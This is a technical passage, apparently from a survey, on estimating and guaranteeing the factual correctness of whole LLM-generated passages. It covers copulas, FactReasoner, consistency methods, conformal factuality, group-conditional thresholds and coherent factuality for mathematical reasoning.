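Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026), in *CopRoute*, raise a more basic difficulty, which is that right-or-wrong outcomes don't determine a unique copula. If two claims each have a 0.9 probability of being true, labels can be used to estimate how often both are true, but this gives the copula's value at only one point. A Gaussian copula with $r=0.42$ gives these claims a label correlation of 0.20, and so does a copula that makes them completely dependent with probability 0.2 and independent otherwise. For two claims at 0.6, the Gaussian copula gives 0.28 and the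 other still gives 0.20. A developer who fits a copula to confident claims and applies it to doubtful ones is therefore relying on the chosen formula, not data. Labels for claims at many levels of confidence would narrow the choice.

CopRoute chooses which models to call for a question so that at least one of them is likely to be right. It orders them by how many past questions each model answered correctly that all the models before it had missed. This simple count did better overall than any fitted model of dependence. Averaged over all the datasets and pool sizes, an order based on a Gaussian copula needed 1.8 to 2.0 more calls per question than the count, and one based on a Bernoulli mixture, the general form of the two-type model, needed about 0.4 more. With 100 models to choose from, however, the mixture needed slightly fewer calls than the count. Dependence did matter, since ordering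 the models by accuracy alone took up to 27 extra calls.

Kasa and colleagues also tried correcting a product of probabilities for dependence. They estimated the probability that all the chosen models would fail by assuming independence, then multiplied it by the ratio of observed to predicted joint failures on past questions. For passages, the equivalent ratio is the observed share of error-free passages divided by the share that independence predicts, which is about 3.8 in the beta-binomial example with 20 claims. The correction didn't improve on assuming independence overall, because the ratio was noisy when so few past questions had made every model in a set fail. The ratio would also be noisy for long passages if few of them were error-free.

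### Linking claims to evidence

Unlike random effects and copulas, which work only with numbers, a graphical model can use the content of the claims. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the claims in a passage and the texts retrieved to check them, called contexts. Each claim and each context is a true-or-false variable. Claims start with a 0.5 probability of being true, and contexts from a trusted source start with 0.99.

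A language model then compares the texts in pairs and outputs whether one entails or contradicts the other, with a probability $p$. Each relation adds a *factor*, a table of weights for the four combinations of true and false. If a context entails a claim, the weight is $1-p$ when the context is true and the claim false, and $p$ in the other three cases. If the context contradicts the claim, the weight is $1-p$ when both are true and $p$ otherwise. The probability of any assignment of true or false to all the texts is proportional to the product of its weights.

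In Marinescu and colleagues' example, one context entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The table gives the weights summed over both possible values of each context.

| | Weight from the supporting context | Weight from the contradicting context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.800 | 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.086 |
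| Claim false | 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.900 | 0.185 |

The claim's probability is $0.086/(0.086+0.185)=0.32$. Adding a third context that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59, because the second context is the only evidence against the claim and is now less likely to be true. For whole passages, FactReasoner approximates each claim's probability with an algorithm called Weighted Mini-Buckets and counts the claim as supported if the probability is above one half.

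Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels. The average precision according to those labels was 0.62. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, alongside FActScore's method of asking the judge directly. F1 combines the share of claims marked as supported that are actually supported with the share of supported claims that were marked as supported.

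| Method | Evidence used | Average precision | F1 | Average error in a passage's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | Each claim's own contexts | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| FactReasoner 1 | Each claim's own contexts | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| FactReasoner 2 | All contexts for the passage | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner 3 | All contexts and relations between them | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

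The improvement came from comparing each claim with all the evidence. The graphical model did no better than the prompt when it used only each claim's own contexts. Relations between contexts added nothing because most contexts agreed. Marinescu and colleagues didn't give the prompt all the evidence, so their test doesn't show whether probabilistic inference is better than a judge that reads all of it.

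The comparisons also take a lot of computation. For 31 claims with three different contexts each, the second version makes about 2,900 comparisons and the third about 11,000. The prompt uses only 31 requests.

FactReasoner has a joint distribution, but it captures little of the dependence that matters for a passage score. Its factors connect claims to contexts and contexts to each other, but never two claims directly, and the same is true of the later description in *FactCorrector* (2026). Two claims that the same context entails with probability 0.8 have a correlation of only 0.013, because the context is almost certainly true in the model and the claims therefore share little uncertainty. If the search finds nothing about an obscure chemist, the claims about the chemist are independent, each with probability 0.5. Marinescu and colleagues report only the probabilities of individual claims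 and the scores computed from them, not the probability that all the claims are true.

The weights also make a context less probable the more claims it entails, because the two weights in an entailment factor add up to 1 for a true context but to $2p$ for a false one. If a single page entails ten claims with probability 0.8 each, and no other evidence bears on them, the page's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.47 and each claim's falls to 0.64. FactReasoner would still mark all ten as supported, since that is above one half, but 0.64 would be a poor measure of confidence in each claim. Setting both weights for a false context to 0.5 would remove the effect.

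A graphical model would need a factor linking the claim about Maren's doctorate to the claim about the meeting that depended on it. Someone would have to estimate the factor's weights from labelled examples of similar pairs. Deducibility graphs, which record which claims follow from which others, could supply the links but not the weights.

### Choosing claims that fit together

An older group of methods looks for truth values that make a set of statements logically consistent. ConCoRD, the method in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), uses a separate program to estimate which of a model's answers entail or contradict each other. It then reranks the answers to favour a consistent set, without retraining the model. Maieutic prompting (Jung and colleagues, 2022) has the model generate statements that support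 or contradict a claim and then resolves the conflicts among them.

Suppose Maren's biography said both that she took her doctorate in Vienna (confidence 0.8) and that she never studied outside Graz (0.7). The two cannot both be true. If the confidences are otherwise independent, the remaining combinations have these probabilities:

| Combination | Weight | Probability after ruling out the contradiction |
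|---|---|---|
| Only Vienna true | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Only Graz true | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Neither true | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.14 |

Choosing the most probable consistent set keeps Vienna and removes Graz. The remaining text looks certain, although confidence in the claim about Vienna has fallen from 0.8 to 0.55. In a passage without contradictions, the method accepts every claim with a confidence above one half, even if the claims are unlikely to all be true.

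Consistency is also weak evidence against errors with a shared cause. In the biography that described the car designer Rory Byrne as an Irish architect, none of the 11 claims was true, yet they fitted together well. Checking whether claims agree will not expose an early error if the language model wrote the later claims to agree with it.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* that earlier consistency methods treat a model's confidences as calibrated. Their method, BTProp, treats these confidences as noisy measurements of hidden truth values. It has the model generate statements related to a starting statement, then does the same for each new statement to form a tree. Some of the generated statements are parts of the statement they came from, and others support it, contradict it or offer a correction.

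The method uses labelled data to estimate how far to trust each measurement. In the paper's data, 65% of true statements received a confidence of at least 0.9, but so did 32% of false ones. If a statement is initially as likely to be true as false, a confidence that high should raise its probability of being true only to $0.65/(0.65+0.32)=0.67$. The method then combines the measurements across the tree. On two collections of statements, it improved the detection of false ones by 3% to 9% over the best earlier methods.

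BTProp treats a compound statement as true exactly when all its parts are, which matches the definition of an all-correct passage. However, its starting assumptions don't suit long passages. The compound statement starts with a probability of 0.5, and if it is false, all combinations with at least one false part are equally likely. For passages of 20 claims, this implies that half are entirely correct and that about half of the claims in the rest are false. If all 20 claims had a confidence of at least 0.9, the model would give the whole passage a probability of 0.997. Treating the claims as independent, each with a 0.67 probability of being true, gives 0.0003. Both calculations use the same confidences, so the difference comes entirely from assumptions about dependence that nobody estimated from passages. Hou and colleagues designed the method for short statements with few parts, where these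 assumptions matter less.

### Learning from whole passages

The simple alternative is to train a predictor on passages labelled 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise. Its inputs could include the average and lowest confidence across the claims, the number of claims and a measure of how well known the subject is. The simplest case is calibrating a single passage score by grouping, as described earlier. Neither method needs a formula for how the claims depend on each other.

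A predictor can also use signals from inside the language model. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) represent a text as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention between them as edges, and train a neural network on these graphs to detect hallucinations. In their tests, the network consistently outperformed other leading methods and showed promise on datasets it was not trained on. Such a network could learn how errors in different parts of a passage are related without anyone specifying a joint distribution. To estimate the all-correct probability, it would need training passages labelled by whether all their claims are correct. If it were trained on the average claim label, it would estimate factual precision instead.

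Labelling whole passages takes somewhat less work than labelling every claim, because an annotator can stop at the first error. In the two-type model, the annotator checks about 14 claims on average in a 20-claim passage. But each passage label provides only one bit of information. A joint model is fitted to all the claim labels, including those in passages that fail the lawyer's test, so it can give useful estimates from less data if its assumptions are roughly right.

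The joint model can also give probabilities that the predictor was not trained to estimate. It can update its estimate after the editor finds a false claim, which the predictor can't do unless its training included the results of such checks. It can also give the chance of five or more errors, for which the predictor would need another set of labels. However, a joint model's all-correct probability can be far off even when the model fits every pair of claims. The Gaussian copula, for example, gave 0.43 instead of 0.64.

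A developer can use the joint model's probability that every claim is correct as one input to the predictor. If the copula gives 0.43 to passages that turn out to be error-free 64% of the time, the predictor can learn to report 0.64. The developer can still use the joint model to update probabilities after a spot check, but that update relies on the copula's original assumptions. The developer should therefore test it separately by hiding most of the labels in some passages, revealing one, and comparing the revised probabilities with the labels still hidden.

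## Guarantees for the whole passage without a model of dependence

A developer who doesn't trust any model of dependence can still give a guarantee for a whole passage. The developer can allow for the worst possible dependence between claims, or measure how often whole labelled passages fail. Both methods delete doubtful claims, and the guarantee covers only the text that remains.

### Preparing for the worst

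The earlier lower limit on the probability that all claims are true comes from the *union bound*, which adds up the claims' probabilities of being false. To guarantee a probability of at least 0.9 that all claims are true, this sum must be at most 0.1. For 20 claims that are equally likely to be true, each must have a probability of at least 0.995. If the probabilities differ, a system can start with the claim most likely to be true and add the next most likely ones as long as the sum stays at or below 0.1.

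In the Maren biography, the first claim has a confidence of 1.0 and uses none of this allowance. The second has a confidence of 0.9 and uses all of it. The system would keep the claims that Maren was a chemist and that she was Austrian. It would delete the other six, three of which are true.

The table shows how many of 20 equally confident claims a system could keep with a 0.9 probability that all the kept claims are true. The last column assumes a shared cause and uses the beta-binomial model with $\rho=0.2$.

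| Confidence of each claim | Kept under the union bound | Kept if claims are independent | Kept with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.995 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Even if the claims were known to be independent, the system could not keep more of them than the union bound allows. The bound removes more text than necessary when claims tend to be true or false together, because it counts the same risk again for every claim. If each passage were either wholly true or wholly false, a system could keep all 20 claims, each with a 0.98 probability of being true, but the bound allows only five.

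Few confidences are accurate enough so close to 1. If a claim's confidence is the share of ten further answers that support it, the only possible value above 0.9 is 1.0. A common misconception can reach 1.0 if all ten answers support it, and the rule would then treat it as free of risk.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the deletion threshold from labelled passages instead. They use conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a threshold so that a stated error rate holds on new ones. The confidences don't have to be calibrated, or even be probabilities, as long as true claims tend to get higher values. The method has four steps.

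1. Collect passages that the model wrote for earlier prompts, split them into claims, give each claim a confidence and label it true or false.
2. For each passage, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the system keeps only claims above the threshold, this is the highest confidence of any false claim, or 0 if the passage has none.
3. Sort the $n$ thresholds from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
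4. In every new passage, delete the claims that are not above this threshold.

Suppose a developer has labelled 19 passages and accepts an error rate of 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the developer takes the 18th smallest threshold. The sorted thresholds might be

0, 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, **0.83**, 0.94.

The system will then delete every claim with a confidence of 0.83 or less. If the Maren biography were a new passage, only the claims at 1.0 and 0.9 would remain, and both are true. The biography's lowest safe threshold is 0.8, the confidence of the false doctorate claim, so any threshold of 0.8 or higher would remove all three errors.

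The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. The new passage also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows it. If the new passage comes from the same source as the other 19, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, and in that case a threshold of 0.83 removes every false claim. With $n$ labelled passages, the same argument gives

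$$P(\text{no false claim remains})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha \qquad\text{if } \alpha\ge\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The condition on $\alpha$ limits how strict the guarantee can be. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 labelled passages. With only 19, the required threshold would be the 20th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete everything.

Only the most confident false claim matters, so an annotator who checks each passage's claims from most to least confident can again stop at the first error. In the Maren biography, that takes three or four checks instead of eight. But the resulting labels work for only one way of computing confidence, so a developer who wants to compare several needs labels for every claim.

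### Two meanings of independence

Conformal factuality requires the passages to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the probabilities would be the same if the passages came in a different order. It places no conditions on the claims within a passage. They can share a cause, influence each other or overlap logically, because each passage contributes only one number, which already reflects how errors are distributed among its claims.

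The method can benefit from dependence by keeping more claims when errors cluster in a few passages. Suppose that each passage has 20 claims, 5% of all claims are false, the accepted error rate is 10%, and many labelled passages are available. If 5% of the passages contain only false claims and the rest contain none, the threshold is 0 and the system deletes almost nothing. If every passage instead contains exactly one false claim and the confidences don't help identify it, the threshold must remove about 90% of the claims, leaving two per passage. The union bound would leave two per passage in both cases.

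Later papers nevertheless call this method "independent". Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, introduced the name *independent factuality* because Mohri and Hashimoto count a passage as factual exactly when each of its claims, taken alone, follows from a reference source. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, likewise write that earlier methods assume independence between claims. Both objections concern what counts as a correct passage, not statistical independence, which the proof doesn't use.

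In the Maren biography, the claims about her doctorate and her meeting with Orth are statistically dependent, and the guarantee still holds. The claim about Orth's profession is true when judged alone, so the guarantee allows it to stay even if the claim about the meeting is removed. The blended biography of Dick Hanley would also count as free of error, because each claim is judged alone.

Dependence between passages does matter. If the 19 labelled passages were all about two chemists, they would show how well the model knows those two, and a passage about a third chemist would not be exchangeable with them. Labelled passages should therefore cover as many subjects as possible, chosen in the same way as the subjects users will ask about.

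### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. They scored confidence in each claim by counting how many of five further answers contained it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

Before filtering, about 25% of the biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 75%. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the steps.

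With a target of 80%, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the filter was shortening most of them rather than keeping some whole and emptying others. The filtered text can satisfy the guarantee and still be of little use. GPT-4 answered one prompt about John Estes with a list of four men of that name, and the filtered text describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, which helps only a user who meant him.

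The guarantee also applies to the list of surviving claims. It covers a rewritten text only if the rewriting neither adds nor removes a claim. A language model can easily add one, as in the filtered biography of Queen Suthida.

An empty passage contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If the filter empties 20% of passages and 90% of all passages are free of error, only 87.5% of the non-empty passages are free of error. A developer should therefore report the share of empty passages next to the guarantee.

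The stated error rate is also an average over possible sets of labelled passages. With 19 labelled passages, the true success rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around 90%, and an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 199, the standard deviation falls to about 2 points. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 passages into halves, using one to set the threshold and the other to test it, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of that variation must come from the test halves, which contained only 25 passages each.

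They also tried a weaker promise, that at least a given fraction of the surviving claims is true, but this saved little extra text.

### When the average hides a group

A 90% guarantee over all passages can hide large differences between subjects. If 97% of filtered passages about well-known subjects are free of error, but only 62% of passages about obscure subjects are, and obscure subjects make up a fifth of the total, the average is still 90%. Someone who asks only about obscure subjects would get an error in more than a third of the passages.

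Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found such differences in biographies GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people. With one threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the number of visits to the person's Wikipedia page. They replaced the single threshold with one that depends on features of the passage. For groups that don't overlap, this means setting a separate threshold for each group. At a 10% error rate, that requires at least nine labelled passages per group, and many more for a stable result. For a continuous feature such as page visits, they fit a curve that estimates, for each number of visits, the threshold that would be enough for 90% of passages.

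The error rate then stayed close to the target at every level of popularity. The filter kept fewer claims about obscure people than about famous ones, so readers interested in obscure people got less text. If the correction makes the guarantee hold at each level of popularity, the guarantee still holds when users begin to ask about obscure people more often. It does not cover a change within a level, such as a new version of the language model.

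These biographies could contain up to three false claims and still count as successes. Cherian and colleagues relaxed the standard because the available confidence scores didn't separate true claims from false ones well. When they required zero errors and also tried to keep most of the text, they could rarely guarantee an error-free biography with a probability above 50%. A limit of three errors may be acceptable to an editor but doesn't help the lawyer.

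Without strong assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee the stated rate for every possible kind of passage only by deleting nearly everything. A developer has to decide in advance which groups or features matter and include them.

Groups can also overlap. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied biographies of 8,541 people written by two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They formed 77 groups from attributes such as nationality, gender and the number of facts recorded about a person in Wikidata, a public database. Standard conformal methods met their target almost exactly over the whole collection, but the average gap from the target within groups reached 10 percentage points in some settings.

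One of their corrections starts from the common threshold and finds the group whose success rate is furthest from the target, giving more weight to large groups. It recomputes the threshold for that group, then repeats both steps until the labelled data show no further improvement. Another correction adds group membership to a regression that predicts each passage's threshold from its claim confidences. The table shows some of that regression's largest improvements and some of its losses on Mistral's biographies with a 90% target, with gaps in percentage points.

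| Group | Gap without group information | Gap with group information |
|---|---|---|
| Few facts in Wikidata | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Few facts in Wikidata, not in sport | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Not in the film database IMDb, not in sport | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Not in IMDb, from Europe or the Middle East | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The groups that gained most are made up of people about whom little is recorded, which fits other evidence that a model's ignorance of its subject is a major shared cause of errors. The losses are smaller and may be partly chance, because even a perfect method would miss the target by about 2.4 points on average for a group with 100 people in the test set. The filters with and without group information kept about the same number of claims overall, so the correction mostly kept more text about some groups and less about others.

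Group information helped less here than when Liu and Wu calibrated individual claims, where it sometimes cut the error by a factor of ten or more. They suggest this may be partly because they had less calibration data. Each biography provides dozens of claim labels but only one threshold.

### A probability for each passage

In its basic form, conformal factuality gives every passage the same score, such as 0.9, and varies only how much text it deletes. Cherian and colleagues also tried a *level-adaptive* method that varies the score instead. It is designed to keep at least 70% of the claims, and it reports whatever probability it can support that the remaining claims are all error-free.

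In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Guaranteeing with 90% probability that the answer contained no false claims required deleting nearly all of it, but lowering the guarantee to 63% allowed almost all of it to stay. The reader then gets a useful text with a warning, and can decide whether a 37% risk of at least one false claim is acceptable.

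To set the level, the method uses one set of labelled passages to learn how large an error rate must be allowed for a passage of a given kind to keep 70% of its claims. It then uses a second set to compute thresholds that make the reported probabilities correct. For example, among passages that receive a probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% should be free of error. The developer can also require this within chosen groups. The reported number is therefore a calibrated probability that every claim in the shortened passage is correct, obtained without a joint model.

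On several thousand medical questions, the reported probabilities ran from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed shares of error-free answers. They went no lower partly because Cherian and colleagues capped the accepted error rate at 50%. As a result, the filter kept less than 70% of the claims for some difficult questions.

Better confidence scores let a filter keep more claims at any guarantee level. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four confidence measures so that filtering would keep as many claims as possible. With the guarantee fixed at 90%, filtering kept an average of 39% of medical claims using this combination, compared with 24% using only agreement between answers.

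All these guarantees concern the labels, which may be wrong. In the medical test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether the claims in them were supported by reference answers. Physicians wrote the reference answers for 201 questions, but language models wrote many of the others. If the judge accepts a false claim in the labelled passages, the threshold will be too low, and the same mistake in the test passages will hide the problem.

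### Keeping a step only with the steps before it

Filtering claims one at a time works badly on mathematics, where a step may make no sense without the ones before it. In an example from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, GPT-4 computes the slope of a line in two ways and then writes "Setting these equal gives". The earlier method deletes the second slope but keeps the equation. Every remaining step is true, but the reader can't tell what is equal to what.

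They therefore define *coherent factuality*. An ordered list of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. To apply the definition, they represent a solution as a *deducibility graph*, in which arrows lead from claims to the claims that depend on them. The *ancestors* of a claim are all the claims it depends on, directly or indirectly, and its *descendants* are all the claims that depend on it. GPT-4o generated the graphs in the main experiments.

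The filter scores each step by its risk instead of its confidence. A step's risk is the share of five further answers that do not contain it. At each threshold, the filter first removes the steps whose risk is too high, then any step whose ancestor has been removed.

Another rule, *descendant weighting*, uses later steps as evidence about earlier ones. It replaces each step's risk with the average of that risk and the median risk of its descendants. Suppose a problem gives a rectangle's perimeter as 20 cm and its length as 6 cm.

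| Step | Rests on | Risk | Risk after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Length and width add up to 10 cm | the question | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2. The width is 4 cm | step 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3. The area is 24 cm² | steps 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.3 and no weighting, filtering each step on its own would remove only step 2. The ancestor rule would also remove step 3, because it depends on step 2. Weighting lowers the risk of step 2 to 0.3, so all three steps stay. Several of the further answers may have reached 24 cm² without stating the width, and the correct area is good evidence that the width was correct.

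The evidence is weaker if a wrong step leads many answers to the same wrong conclusion. The conclusion then looks safe and makes the wrong step look safer too. The guarantee still holds, because the labelled solutions include such cases, which push the threshold towards more deletion.

The calibration is the same as before, except that each labelled solution now contributes the risk at which its filtered text first stops being coherently factual. Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that if the solutions are exchangeable, a new filtered solution is coherently factual with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This lower bound holds even if the graphs are bad, because a bad graph changes the filter but we can still measure from the labels how often that filter fails. If the graphs are good and every original solution contains an error, the probability is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so the filter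 doesn't delete much more than it needs to.

The proof assumes that annotators judge the filtered solutions directly. Judging every candidate text takes a lot of work, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also had annotators mark each step as correct or not, assuming its ancestors were true, and then used the graph to label the filtered solutions. With this method, an arrow missing from the graph can make an unsupported step look supported. On the mathematics problems, thresholds set with these labels still met the target when tested against the direct judgments.

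### Results on mathematics

On problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the coherent filter kept close to 80% of the steps at 90% factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85% factuality. The earlier filter had been calibrated for a different definition of factuality, so it predictably fell short of its target when annotators applied the coherent one.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also took the output of the earlier filter and deleted any step that was missing an ancestor. The resulting solutions were coherent but tended to exceed the requested reliability, which means the method removed more text than necessary. Applying the ancestor rule before setting the threshold is better because the calibration then accounts for the rule.

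They then gave the filtered solutions back to the model to complete. The table shows how often the completed solutions contained an error.

| Target error rate of the filter | Original solutions | Completed after coherent filtering | Completed after filtering steps singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 28% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 28% | 14% | 19% |

With a 5% target, steps filtered one at a time were almost no help. A strict filter leaves few steps, and if those are also disconnected, the model may have little to build on. The percentages are rough because the calibration set contained only 50 problems. The guarantee does not cover the completed solutions, because the model added steps that no filter checked.

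The method needs a capable model to draw the graphs. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that all ten of the GPT-4o graphs they checked met the conditions for the upper bound, but only four of ten by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did. GPT-4o also had trouble with long solutions containing many claims, where readers most need help.

### Correcting while writing

Mo and colleagues apply a similar definition to scientific problems, but their system checks each statement while the model is still writing, against physical laws and the statements already accepted. If a statement fails, such as a claim that the normal force does work on a block sliding down a fixed incline, the system returns to the accepted text and tries another continuation. This could stop an early error from affecting later steps, which a filter applied to the finished text cannot do.

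On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, they report 91.7% scientific validity at an accepted error rate of 10%, but only 50.1% of the final answers were correct. Evidently, guaranteeing one does not guarantee the other. The 50.1% is barely above the 49.8% they give for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Their figure for GPT-4 is 45.8% in one place and 43.5% in another, so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

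Retrying also affects calibration. Suppose a system generates biographies of Maren until one keeps most of its claims after filtering. That biography is not exchangeable with labelled passages from a single attempt, because the system selected it for its high confidences. For the guarantee to apply to it, the labelled passages must be produced by the same procedure, including the retries.

A system that checks text as it appears could also guarantee how much of the text so far is sound. Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that if a list of claims is coherently factual, so is any list made by removing claims from its end. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) addresses guarantees for the opening parts of a model's reasoning.

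### Why biographies resist the graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried to build deducibility graphs for biographies, but the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which a claim depends on itself. The researchers' explanation is that the facts in a biography have no inherent order of deduction. For example, Maren's childhood in Linz doesn't follow from her profession, and neither follows from her medal.

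The ancestor rule can delete too much when one claim in a biography implies another. The dated medal claim implies the undated one, so a graph might include an arrow from the first to the second. Deleting the dated claim because its date is doubtful would then also delete the safer claim that she received the medal. The graph can also contain cycles when two claims imply each other, such as "Maren married Orth" and "Orth married Maren."

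A more useful graph for prose would record which claims would be pointless without others. The claim about Orth's profession would depend on the claim about the meeting, so deleting the claim about the meeting would delete both. Such a graph would have few arrows, and most claims would stand alone, as they do in Mohri and Hashimoto's method. With direct labels, the lower bound would hold for this graph too, although Rubin-Toles and colleagues did not test a graph of this kind.

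The graph would not need arrows for dependence caused by a lack of information about the subject. If the model has almost no information about some chemists, the labelled passages about them will contain confident errors, which raise the threshold. The higher threshold protects readers on average, but the guarantee can hold for obscure chemists like Maren only if the threshold takes the subject's obscurity into account.
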